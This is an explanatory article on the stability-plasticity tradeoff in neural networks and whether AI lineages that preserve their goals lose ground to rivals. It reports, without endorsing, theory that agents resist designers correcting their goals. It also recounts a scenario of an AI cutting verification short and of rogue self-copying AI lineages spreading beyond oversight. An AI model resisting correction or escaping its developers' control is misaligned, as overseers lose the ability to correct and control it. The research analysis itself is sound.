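# The stability-plasticity tradeoff and the cost of preserving goals in self-modifying AI

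## What is the stability-plasticity tradeoff, and why might it cost an AI that protects its goals?

The stability-plasticity tradeoff is the tension between two abilities that a useful learner needs. Stability is the ability to keep what it learned earlier while it learns something new. Plasticity is the ability to acquire knowledge or behaviour from new experience. Steps that raise one often lower the other. Psychologists and neuroscientists study the tradeoff in brains, and computer scientists study it in artificial neural networks, where it can be severe. It matters to the theory of advanced AI because an AI's goals may be among the things it learned earlier. If so, an AI that modifies itself while holding its goals fixed might learn more slowly than a rival that lets its goals change, and might eventually lose out to it.

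### Training and forgetting

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a program feeds the network one small batch of examples after another. For each batch, it measures the error in the outputs and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The basic procedure doesn't mark any weights as belonging to earlier batches, so a shift that helps with the current batch can spoil an answer that was right before. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) points out that order matters too, because update A followed by update B can leave a network in a different state than B followed by A.

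In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen showed how badly new learning can damage what a network has already learned. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. They trained a standard network of the period on the seventeen addition facts that involve a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the seventeen facts that involve a two. Within five trials, its score on the ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. After five more it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network answered none of them correctly. People forget more gradually, as Barnes and Underwood found when they had volunteers pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then pair the same syllables with different adjectives.

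Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities after training on something new. The problem persisted as networks grew. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to learn skills one after another without losing the old ones.

French explains the forgetting geometrically, treating every possible setting of the weights as a point in a space. Training on the ones moves the network to a point where it gets the ones right. Training on the twos then moves it to a point where it gets the twos right, but nothing ensures that this second point also suits the ones. This happens because the network uses the same set of weights for every lesson. An engineer cannot simply remove this sharing, because it also lets the network generalise from familiar examples to unfamiliar ones. Some early remedies made the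 network's internal codes sparser, with fewer units active for each pattern. They reduced the forgetting but, at least in some domains, made the network generalise less well.

A failed test does not always mean that the old knowledge is gone. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French also reviews, measured how long a network took to relearn material it seemed to have lost, and found that it often relearned very quickly. Later work found deeper forgetting. It is therefore unclear, for goals as well as arithmetic, whether a little retraining would restore something that has vanished from behaviour.

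*Comparison of Input-Data Matrix Representations Used for Continual Learning* gives a typical pair of measures for stability and plasticity. The forgetting measure, FM, is the average drop from the model's best score on each earlier task to its current score, and stability is 1 − FM. Plasticity is the score on the new task once training has settled, divided by the number of passes through the data needed to reach it. With accuracy as the score, McCloskey and Cohen's network ends with a forgetting measure of 1 and a stability of 0. Only the plasticity measure includes learning speed, which the argument about competing AIs depends on.

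### Stability without immutability

By 1989, the brain theorist Stephen Grossberg was already calling the general problem the stability-plasticity dilemma. In *Brain Learning, Attention, and Consciousness* he presents it as the problem of how a brain can learn quickly without wiping out its past knowledge. His answer, set out in *Adaptive resonance theory* (2013), is a theory of how the brain learns to categorise a changing world without erasing earlier memories. Models of this kind assign an unfamiliar input to an unused unit and leave the connections that hold older memories unchanged.

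Grossberg's dilemma is between too much plasticity and too much stability. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) observe that work on neural computation has mostly treated the two as separate subjects.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) argues that in continual learning, where training goes on throughout a system's working life, a learner can be stable without being immutable. On this account, new learning can overwrite a weight or a stored record without reducing stability, provided the change doesn't damage an ability that still applies or that the learner may need again. Dropping a belief that new evidence has refuted is therefore not a failure of stability. Nor is every fall in performance, since a learner may retain an old skill intact and fail only to recognise when to use it.

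The same distinction applies to goals. An agent that wants to keep its goals does not have to keep its weights, and it can rewrite as much of itself as it likes provided its goals stay the same. A large part of the dispute is over whether it can do this without sacrificing much.

The cost of protection is the new learning that an agent forgoes, or the extra compute that it uses, because it protects earlier training. Meinert and colleagues list three ways for an agent to look stable. It can stop updating, replay all its past experience during new training, or give every task a separate model. Only the first sacrifices plasticity outright. The definition includes compute because the other two require storage, model size or computation that grows without limit as experience accumulates.

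Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new after long training, whether or not anything protects what it learned earlier. It is easy to confuse with the slowdown caused by protecting earlier learning. An agent that doesn't protect its goals can lose plasticity as much as one that does, so this loss doesn't automatically give either an advantage. Only the slowdown caused by protection counts against the agent that protects its goals.

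### Why an agent would guard its goals

So far the earlier training could be anything, addition tables included. Why would an AI single out its goals for protection?

The standard argument for goal protection concerns self-modification, which means any change that an agent makes to its own weights, code, instructions or memory, or to those of its successors. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would protect its goals from modification. In a talk that March, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasoned that an agent chooses actions by their expected effect on its goals, and that changing itself is an action with unusually long consequences. A faster algorithm would help the agent for the rest of its existence, but an accidental change to its goals would do harm for just as long, as judged by its present goals. Omohundro's example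 is an agent that loves books until a mutation or a malicious suggestion turns it into one that burns them. Because the book-loving agent can foresee this, it has a reason to study itself before making changes, to write its goals down explicitly and to protect that record.

Goal preservation is an AI's effort to ensure that its later versions and descendants pursue its present goals. It guards against goal drift, a change in goals across time or generations that the earlier version did not choose.

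Omohundro allowed exceptions. One is a contrived case in which the goal refers to its own stored representation. Another is strategic: an agent might deliberately acquire a taste for revenge, and let others see it, to deter attack. The most relevant exception here is when storing the goals takes up significant resources, so that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. Omohundro thought this unlikely, but it implies that an agent could have reason to give up some of its goals when keeping them is enough of a burden. He had storage in mind, but slower learning would also be a burden.

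Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and found that it holds only for agents of a certain kind. In their model an agent at each step chooses an action in the world, and along with it either the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the utility function (the numerical statement of its goals) that it will have at the next step. It ranks its options by a sum:

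value of an option = expected [ utility of the next step + γ × value of everything after ]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. Two details are left open. Which utility function does the scoring, the present one or the one the agent is about to adopt? And does the agent predict its later actions from its present policy, or from the policy it will really have by then?

The answers yield three kinds of agent:

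- A *hedonistic* agent scores the future with its future utility function. Its best move is to adopt a function that returns 1 whatever happens, which earns the highest total possible, 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to make exactly this change. It then has no further reason to play well.
- An *ignorant* agent scores with its present utility function but predicts that its present policy will stay in charge whatever it does to itself. It is therefore indifferent to self-modification and may wreck itself by accident.
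- A *realistic* agent scores with its present utility function and predicts with the policy it will really have. The chess program, built this way, leaves the bug alone, because a successor content with any result would win fewer games.

The main theorem concerns the realistic agent. If its first policy is optimal, then every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches. Its self-modifications are therefore harmless, but only by the original goals, and Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent will resist designers who want to correct a badly specified goal. They also consider designers who intend the agent's utility function to change as it learns more about what they value. A realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that does not learn in this way, so preserving its goals directly prevents one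 kind of learning.

The theorem has limited relevance to real networks because it assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification will do and has a utility function it can hold fixed while everything else changes. Everitt and colleagues themselves want to relax the first assumption. A realistic agent also does not preserve its goals unconditionally. It maximises expected success by its present goals, so it could accept a risky upgrade if refusing meant certain defeat by a rival.

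### The argument in four premises

*Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI*, a forum post in circulation by October 2022, centres on a choice of this kind. An AI that wants to make paperclips needs a faster successor, and checking that the successor will share its goal takes two days. It then detects a rival system, already running as 1,193 copies, several of which are trying out new versions of themselves with little concern for what those versions will want. The first AI calculates that it will fall irreversibly behind unless it releases its successor within two hours, so it shortens the check and hopes the successor will still share its goal. The post claims more generally that systems willing to copy and modify themselves recklessly have a strategic advantage over systems that are not.

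In that story, protecting its goals slows the AI down because checking takes time. The stability-plasticity tradeoff suggests that protection would also make learning itself harder, even if checking were instant.

Two more definitions are necessary before the argument can be stated exactly. A lineage is an AI system together with all the copies and modified versions that descend from it. Fitness is the rate at which a lineage multiplies or gains resources, compared with its rivals. Fitness in this sense is no measure of success by the lineage's own lights: a lineage can spread everywhere while abandoning all that its founder wanted. The argument then runs:

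1. An AI's goals sit in the same changeable parameters as its skills.
2. Protecting those goals restricts what the AI can learn.
3. A lineage that learns less has lower fitness.
4. Rival lineages that do not protect their goals exist, and competition with them lasts long enough to matter.

Therefore, lineages that preserve their goals lose ground to lineages that do not.

The obvious application is to rogue AI, meaning systems that run and acquire resources outside the control of their developers and any lawful operator. Lineages of these systems might copy and retrain themselves as they compete with each other, with nobody able to stop the competition.

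All four premises are open to dispute. Omohundro would dispute the first. He granted that designers might at first bury an AI's goals inside an algorithm, but he expected the AI to extract them and state them explicitly. The model of Everitt and colleagues assumes from the start that goals are stored separately. The forum post describes a harder case, a paperclip-maker that began as a large neural network. When it inspects a copy of itself, it finds a cluster of neurons that seems to represent paperclips, but it only vaguely understands how the rest of the network fits together.

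One objection to the second premise is that some networks learn new things without losing old ones. French reports that when McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain, its later learning in that domain no longer caused catastrophic interference. If old and new lessons fit together, there may be little interference to protect against. Whether a limit remains even for the best possible learner is a separate, more mathematical question.

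Contrary to the third premise, a lineage needs more than learning in order to multiply, because its successors also have to work. In the forum post's story, many of the successors that the rival hastily builds do not work at all, and a lineage that fills its computers with broken successors is not obviously fitter than a more careful one.

The fourth depends a lot on how long the contest lasts. Suppose protection makes a lineage grow 1% less per generation than a rival of equal initial size. After ten generations it is still about 90% as large as the rival, but after a hundred it is only about 37% as large. The difference would therefore matter little in a short contest. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a scenario in which the contest is very short, because the first AI to improve itself fast enough cripples rivals that were only slightly behind. Its goals then face no competition.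 The forum post's own forecast applies only if no such winner emerges. In that case, it suggests, the pressure to cut corners might last forever if some lineages begin to spread into space where nobody can oversee them.

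## Does protecting earlier training necessarily limit new learning?

An agent that protects its goals learns less only if the protection blocks changes that a new lesson requires. This depends partly on the method of protection and partly on whether any single setting of the agent's weights could satisfy both the old lesson and the new one. Most methods penalize changes to important weights, replay old data, or use separate or added parameters.

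### Penalties, replay and added parameters

The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Suppose a network has finished task A and must now learn task B. Ordinary training would reduce only the loss on task B, the loss being a number that measures the network's error. EWC reduces a larger sum:

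L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. The number λ sets how much task A matters relative to task B. Fᵢ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix and estimates how much performance on task A depends on weight i. Each term of the sum acts like a spring that pulls a weight back towards its old value, and the springs are stiffer on weights that matter more to task A.

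An example with a single weight shows how protecting task A can limit learning on task B. Suppose task A left the weight θ at 0, and the loss on task B is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. With λF = 0, training on task B moves the weight all the way to 1. With λF = 1 it stops at 0.5, and with λF = 9 it stops at 0.1, however long training continues.

The formula approximates something that has no such defect. As Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, explains, a learner could keep a full probability distribution over its weights and update it by Bayes' rule:

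p(θ | old and new data) ∝ p(θ | old data) × p(new data | θ)

This update loses nothing from the old data, even if the learner has since deleted it. But nobody can compute the full distribution for a large network, so EWC replaces it with a bell curve centred on the old weights and treats the weights as independent. Some of EWC's limit on new learning may therefore come from this approximation rather than from stability itself.

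Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They made each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a new fixed pattern. When they penalized changes to all weights equally, the network remembered the first task fairly well but could not learn the second well. When they penalized changes to each weight according to its importance to the first task, the network learned both. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in rotation. The agent without EWC never learned to play more than one game at a time, while the agent with EWC learned several. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They found that EWC led to much less forgetting than plain training but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

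EWC needs little memory. It stores an old value and an importance score for each weight, and because quadratic penalties can be summed into one, storage need not grow with the number of tasks. Its main drawback is that it restricts new learning, and it can still fail to protect earlier training. In *Context Channel Capacity*, Cheng (2026) trained networks on five pairs of digits in turn and then tested them on all ten digits. EWC scored 18.9%, against 18.7% for a network with no protection. An example from Adel suggests why this test is so hard. A network that learns to tell 1 from 2, and later 7 from 8, must eventually tell 1 from 7 without ever having trained on the two together, and penalizing changes to the old weights cannot supply that comparison.

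Replay keeps some of the old examples and mixes them into later training. It scored 85.9% in Cheng's test, but it takes extra storage and compute. If a fifth of the training data is old, the network needs 1.25 times as many steps to see the same number of new examples. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) saw this slowdown in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* when they trained one network on all the data so far with a fixed number of batches. By the third task, only a third of its examples were new, and it learned that task more slowly than the other networks did. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought replay was impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored examples would grow in proportion. Still, replay doesn't rule out any setting of the weights, so a learner with enough compute can make up for the lost speed.

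The third family gives each task its own parameters. Progressive networks, for instance, freeze the old weights and add new ones for every task. They forget nothing, but they grow steadily with the number of tasks. A hypernetwork is a more compact design that generates another network's weights from a signal identifying the current task. In Cheng's test it scored 98.8% with no forgetting, but its accuracy fell by 97.6 points when Cheng gave it the wrong signal, so a system like this depends on identifying the task correctly. The hypernetwork's own weights also stay fixed after a round of joint training, so the result does not show that it can keep learning unforeseen tasks without a tradeoff.

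### Gradient projection

Farajtabar and colleagues protect old learning differently, by removing from each update the part that would disturb what the network already does. This makes it easy to calculate how much the protection limits new learning.

A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which some quantity rises fastest. Ordinary training computes the gradient g of the new task's loss and takes a small step against it, from w to w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. Now let v be the gradient of the network's output on an old example. A small step Δ changes that output by roughly v·Δ, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the step is at right angles to v, this sum is zero and the old output stays where it was, at least to a first approximation. So the method subtracts from g the part that lies along v:

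g̃ = g − [(g·v)/(v·v)] v

and steps along −g̃ instead. When there are many directions to protect, it first makes them perpendicular to one another and then subtracts the part along each.

The loss on the new task falls by about η(g·g̃). The part removed from g is perpendicular to g̃, so g·g̃ equals the squared length of g̃, which is never negative. A small enough step therefore reduces this loss unless g lies entirely within the protected directions.

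If a network has two weights, a new-task gradient of (3, 4) and a protected direction of (1, 0), protection removes the gradient's (3, 0) component and leaves a step of (0, 4). First-order progress per step falls from 3² + 4² = 25 units to 4² = 16, or 64% of the original, so the same progress takes about 1.6 times as many small steps. A higher learning rate could also make up the difference, but Farajtabar and colleagues found that high rates weaken the protection, because the protected direction is only accurate near the old weights.

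The 36% reduction in progress is for a network with two weights, and real networks have far more. Suppose a network has d weights and the protected directions are k perpendicular directions chosen at random. Add further perpendicular directions until there are d in all. By Pythagoras, the squared length of g is the sum of the squares of its parts along all d of them. Because the directions are random, each accounts for 1/d of the total on average, so removing k of them removes an average of k/d of the progress. Protecting a thousand random directions in a network of a million weights would reduce progress by an average of 0.1%.

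The network that Farajtabar and colleagues used for MNIST has about 90,000 weights, and they kept 200 directions from each task. By the fifth task that makes 800 protected directions, which would cost less than 1% of progress if they were random. This is how accurate the networks were after training on five pixel-shuffling tasks:

| Training method | First task | Fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 60.6% | 92.4% |
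| EWC | 64.5% | 93.0% |
| Gradient projection | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| All data so far, same number of batches | 93.2% | 88.4% |

Projection preserved much more of the performance on the first task than plain training did, and it did not reduce performance on the fifth. But these scores were measured at the end of training, so they would not show modestly slower learning.

Real gradients are not random. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how much pairs of tasks rely on the same weights. Two lightly shuffled versions of MNIST used similar weights throughout the network. Heavily shuffled versions used more separate weights in the early layers but still shared the layers near the output. A new gradient can thus fall largely within the protected directions, in which case protecting them removes a fraction of it far above k/d.

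Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, use this concentration. After each task, they find a small set of directions that captures most of the activity in each layer and protect them. *InfLoRA* (2024) describes a procedure that adds directions until they account for a chosen share of the squared size of the layer's inputs, with the protected set growing after every task. But the gradient for a layer's weights is built from that layer's inputs, so if a new task's inputs all fall within the protected directions, the layer can't change, however many weights it has.

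Overlap between tasks can also help, since the same change may improve both. Strict projection blocks that change along with the harmful ones. A-GEM, another method in the comparison by Farajtabar and colleagues, blocks only steps that would raise the loss on stored old examples. It scored 85.5% on the first task and 93.9% on the fifth, beating projection on both.

Projection also uses a lot of memory. Each stored direction has one number per weight, so 800 of them take up 800 times as much space as the network. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls storing all the old gradients prohibitive in deep learning. The protection is only approximate in practice. In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved that projection is robust to forgetting, but only in an idealised regime where the network behaves as though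 its outputs depended linearly on its weights. In a real network, the gradients change as the weights do, so the stored directions go out of date.

### Slower learning and permanent loss

The 64% figure doesn't show whether the network learns the new task late or never learns it fully. Two invented tasks show the difference. In both, the network starts with its weights at (0, 0) and protection holds w₁ at 0.

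The loss on one task is ½(3w₁ + 4w₂ + 1)², and its gradient at the start is (3, 4). Even with w₁ fixed at 0, setting w₂ to −¼ brings the loss to zero. The protected network still gets there, but more slowly, because each small step removes only 64% as much of the remaining error.

The loss on the other task is ½(w₁ + 3)² + ½(w₂ + 4)². Its gradient at the start is also (3, 4). This time the protected network does best at w₂ = −4, which lowers the loss from 12.5 to 4.5, leaving 36% of the initial loss that it cannot remove.

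With the same gradient, protecting earlier training can therefore either slow new learning or permanently limit it, depending on whether some setting of the weights satisfies both the old demands and the new ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect that such a setting usually exists close to the old one, because a large network has many settings that perform equally well. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) supports part of this by analyzing deep linear networks, which are simplified networks without the usual nonlinear step between layers. In these networks, many different weight settings implement exactly the same function, so the stability-plasticity dilemma need not apply to the network as a whole, even if individual weights have to change. But having many ways to perform the old task does not guarantee that one of them also performs the new task.

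Sometimes none does. *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks* (2026) derives a limit for two tasks that attach different labels to the same inputs. Let r be the share of inputs on which the labels disagree, and score each task by a = e^(−loss), which is 1 for perfect performance. Then

a₁ × a₂ ≤ 4^(−r)

If the labels disagree everywhere, r is 1 and the product cannot exceed ¼. A network that treats the two tasks equally can then score no more than ½ on each, the same as guessing. A larger network would do no better, but a cue that identifies the current task removes the conflict.

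This suggests that protecting an agent's goals permanently limits its learning mainly where a task requires behavior those goals rule out. Learning organic chemistry or a faster sorting algorithm need not require such behavior, though the agent may still learn more slowly if the new knowledge relies on the same weights as the goals.

### What the impossibility results assume

Several papers claim to show that the tradeoff is unavoidable. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) make the most careful argument in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, published at the peer-reviewed International Conference on Machine Learning. For each task, they consider the set of weight settings that pass some chosen test. An optimal learner must always hold a setting that belongs to the sets for all tasks so far. They prove that finding such a setting is in general NP-hard, meaning at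 least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an optimal learner needs a perfect memory.

An example with a single weight shows why the learner needs memory. Suppose task 1 can be done with any value from 0 to 10, and the learner settles on 2. Task 2 can then be done with any value from 7 to 12. Any value from 7 to 10 would suit both tasks, but a learner that has kept only the 2 can't know that. Because it can't predict the next task, it has to remember every value that works for the tasks so far.

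These are worst-case results. Knoblauch and colleagues place almost no restriction on which tasks may arrive, and a learner that sees a narrower range may face a much easier problem. Their simplest illustration of hardness is a linear model whose error on every data point must stay within a limit. If the learner keeps its data, each point amounts to a pair of linear inequalities, and linear programming takes only polynomial time to find weights that satisfy them all. So any hardness in this example must come from the form in which the learner stores its old solutions. The theorems concern the memory and compute that perfect retention requires, and do not show that a learner with enough of both must learn less. Knoblauch and colleagues use the result to explain why replay tends to beat penalties such as EWC.

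Cheng's unreviewed preprint describes an "impossibility triangle" in which a learner that repeatedly updates one set of weights cannot combine zero forgetting, a fixed number of weights, and training on each task's data only when it arrives. According to the proof, if the weights can hold C bits and each of K independent tasks needs at least R bits, the learner must lose something once K exceeds C/R. For example, a million 32-bit weights hold at most 32 million bits, enough for at most 3,200 tasks that each need 10,000 bits. The proof does not rule out zero forgetting below that limit. It also assumes the tasks are independent, whereas related tasks can share bits.

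Even if the triangle holds, it threatens goals less than skills. If an agent's goals take up a fixed number of bits, the agent can overwrite its other bits any number of times.

Cheng also claims that a network with no task-identifying signal must forget as much as possible, whatever its learning algorithm. Cheng's experiments contradict this. Among the methods that score zero on Cheng's measure of such a signal, average forgetting ranges from 97.6% for EWC to 6.1% for a method that transforms the weights continuously, with replay at 12.5%. The proof also has a gap, because Cheng drops a −1 from a lower bound, which makes the bound stronger than the derivation supports.

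In another preprint, *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning*, Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025) reach a similarly bleak conclusion. They measure capacity by a loss, so higher values are worse, and prove that this measure grows without limit if tasks keep changing, even slightly. But they assume that certain gradients, and the change in the data from task to task, always stay above some fixed positive number, and a sum of infinitely many such terms must grow without limit. The theorem does not cover a learner that finds a setting suited to all its tasks, because the gradient there is zero. The measure also sums losses over tasks, so it can keep rising while the loss on each task stays level.

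The experiments are more informative than the theorem. A small network learned twenty sine-wave tasks in sequence with replay, and it did worse the more each task differed from the last. Two small language models also performed worse as they were trained on new bodies of text, even with replay supplying 20% of the data. This is evidence that replay can fail to prevent forgetting, but not that it stopped the models from learning the new text.

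### When old and new learning are compatible

Two unreviewed preprints from 2026 approach the matter from the other side and state conditions under which old and new learning can coexist. Javidnia (2026), in *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning*, defines compatibility as

κ = (squared length of the gradient after projection) / (squared length before)

In the example with the gradient (3, 4), κ is 16/25, the same 64% as before. Javidnia proves that, under certain conditions, a protected step reduces the loss by at least κ/3 times as much as an unprotected step from the same starting point. In the example, that guarantees only 21%. The division by three allows for curvature in the loss, which in the worst case halves the gain from the protected step and increases the gain from the unprotected step by half (½ divided by 1½ is a third). The proof assumes that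 steps are small relative to this curvature and that its approximations hold along each whole step. Because it covers only one update at a time, it doesn't show whether protection slows learning or permanently limits it.

Javidnia also tested the idea experimentally, starting from identical copies of a network and varying κ while holding fixed how much the network would have learned without protection and how much old behaviour it had to retain. The higher the compatibility, the more new learning lasted. This held for two quite different network designs and for both images and text, although curvature limited the experiment at larger updates. The full method needs a lot of extra computation. If the result holds up, how much protection limits new learning depends heavily on what the agent is trying to learn.

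*Generalized Residual Closure* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for old and new learning to be compatible, but only for a model in which the effects of an edit are strictly proportional to the edit. They are compatible if and only if some edit reduces the new error and leaves the old learning unchanged. With w₁ protected, a gradient of (3, 4) meets the condition, but a gradient of (3, 0) does not. Meeting the condition guarantees only that some progress is possible, so the invented task that kept 36% of its loss forever would still count as compatible.

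Li and colleagues also show that protecting a behaviour never leaves fewer safe edits than protecting the exact internal arrangement that produces it, because any edit that preserves the arrangement also preserves the behaviour. Other edits may change the arrangement but preserve the behaviour, and an agent that protects its goals rather than its weights can use them. The theorem does not establish how much extra freedom this gives the agent, and there may be none. Li and colleagues warn that in a nonlinear network, an edit that looks safe at first can do damage by the time it is complete, so the learner has to check its old behaviour before accepting the change. Conversely, a network with no safe small step available might still reach a joint solution by a longer route.

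*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* argues that a learner with some free capacity may still be unable to keep revising itself over a lifetime if protection keeps accumulating and it hasn't learned when to relax obsolete constraints. An agent that protects only its goals can let most other constraints lapse. But if it locks in more weights with each new skill to make sure the skill serves those goals, its constraints will accumulate as they would in any other learner.

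### Giving up protection does not keep a network plastic

A rival AI that protects none of its earlier training can still lose plasticity. Dohare and colleagues reported this loss in deep networks in *Nature* in 2024. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual signs: some neurons hardly respond to any input, the network's internal features collapse into fewer independent dimensions, and the loss function becomes so sharply curved that training is unstable. Networks trained in instalments also often generalise worse than networks trained from scratch.

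FIRE partially resets a network after it trains on one dataset and before it trains on the next. It replaces each weight matrix W with the nearest matrix that satisfies WᵀW = I, which neither stretches nor shrinks the signals passing through it. If a layer has come to multiply signals in one direction by 3 and in another by 0.1, the reset makes it multiply both by 1, so new data that varies in the second direction can influence the network again. Choosing the nearest such matrix keeps as much of the old weights as possible. FIRE adds less than 1% to training time, and it outperformed both plain continued training and standard resets on image, language and control tasks.

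Han and colleagues assume that the network still has access to its past data. In the language experiment, for example, the later training mixed the original text with the new text. Their results therefore don't show that a reset would preserve old abilities without replaying old data. This limitation matters for an agent whose goals are in its weights, because a reset that rewrites every matrix might disturb those goals, and the agent would want to check them afterwards. A rival that doesn't care about preserving its goals could skip the check, although a careless reset would also wipe out its skills.

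Constraining a network's weights can also preserve its ability to learn. Some of the methods that Han and colleagues review do this by holding the weights near their initial values. The constraint has to be strong enough to keep plasticity from declining, but not so strong that it slows learning.

Plasticity is not worth maximising for its own sake either. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) define plasticity differently, as the information that flows from an agent's observations to its actions. When they had an agent maximise this quantity in a small two-room grid world, it headed for the room where every action moved it to a random place, so an agent can be extremely responsive to its surroundings without gaining any control over them.

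Learning things one after another also has a drawback that neither kind of agent can avoid just by choosing how much earlier training to protect. According to *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026), even a learner with perfect stability and perfect plasticity would generalise less well than one trained on all the data at once. In its experiments, simultaneous training helped even when every instalment of data came from the same distribution. A lineage that optimises only for performance therefore has a reason to keep its old data and train on old and new together, which would also protect much of its earlier training. A rival that replays the same data to preserve its goals would then be at little disadvantage.

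## How much does retention cost current language models?

After their main training, language models learn new tasks through fine-tuning, a further round of training on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce sample answers, which usually come from people or from another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. Since 2025, several research groups have found that RL preserves much more of a model's existing abilities than SFT does. If a model can keep its old abilities through RL with almost no loss in how well it learns new tasks, the second premise of the argument, that protection restricts learning, looks weak.

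### Comparing methods at equal new-task performance

A low forgetting score means little by itself, because a model that learns nothing also forgets nothing. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, faced this problem when they trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, to follow instructions more exactly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised its accuracy by 25.2 points and lowered its average on other tasks by 27.8. Reinforcement learning (RL) raised its accuracy by only 18.4 points and lowered the average by 3.4. RL might have forgotten less partly because it learned less. That explanation doesn't fit their other two tasks, where RL raised accuracy more than SFT did: by 14.6 points against 11.1 on general-knowledge questions, and by 60.4 against 25.5 on arithmetic puzzles. In both cases, performance on other tasks held steady under RL and fell by more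 than 36 points under SFT.

A fairer method is to train many versions of the model with different settings and plot each version's old-task score against its new-task score. The Pareto frontier is the set of versions that can't be improved on one score without lowering the other. Comparing two training methods' frontiers at the same new-task score shows how much old ability the model loses under each method. A flat frontier means that the model can learn the new task without losing old ability.

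Forgetting depends heavily on the training settings. Chen and colleagues reduced forgetting during supervised fine-tuning by lowering the learning rate, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) drew these frontiers for four tasks. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on maths problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. To measure forgetting, they gave the language model six standard tests of abilities such as common sense, general knowledge and programming, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. For each task they trained dozens of versions with each method. The RL runs rewarded only success, with no penalty for moving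 away from the original model.

The RL frontiers were almost flat, while the SFT frontiers sloped downwards, most steeply in maths, where even small gains on the new task came with a sharp loss of old ability. In chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some old ability at modest new-task accuracy but lost it quickly as that accuracy rose.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict the forgetting. This took far more training runs than were practical with language models, so they built a toy version. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as the answer "even", so there were many ways to do the task perfectly. They then trained the network on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

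One of their SFT versions taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Suppose that the original network, shown an even digit, gave each of the five even answers a 20% chance. A retrained network that gives 0 a 96% chance and the others 1% each is no more accurate, but its outputs have changed a great deal. KL divergence measures the change:

KL(old‖new) = Σ old(y) × log [old(y) / new(y)]

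where y runs over the possible answers. Here it comes to about 2.1. For a network that keeps the even spread it is zero.

KL divergence, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting of the clothing task with an R² of 0.96, so a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation. Results from RL and SFT fell on the same curve. The size of the change in the weights was a much poorer predictor, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on how Shenfeld and colleagues measured it. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71, and they attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates.

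RL and SFT differ both in the algorithm and in the answers the model trains on, so the curve alone can't show which causes the forgetting. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated an "oracle" for each digit, which is the perfectly accurate distribution of answers closest to the original network's own. It keeps the network's relative preferences among the correct answers and drops the incorrect ones. SFT on answers drawn from the oracle caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on answers generated by an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. The forgetting therefore comes from training on answers unnecessarily far from the model's own, rather than from supervised training itself. The oracle can be calculated only because the toy network has ten possible outputs, whereas nobody can list every correct solution to a maths problem to find the nearest ones.

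### Learning from the model's own answers

RL gets close to the oracle with a simpler method. It is on-policy, so the model trains on answers it currently produces. Training shifts probability among answers the model is already reasonably likely to give, with no outside text as a target.

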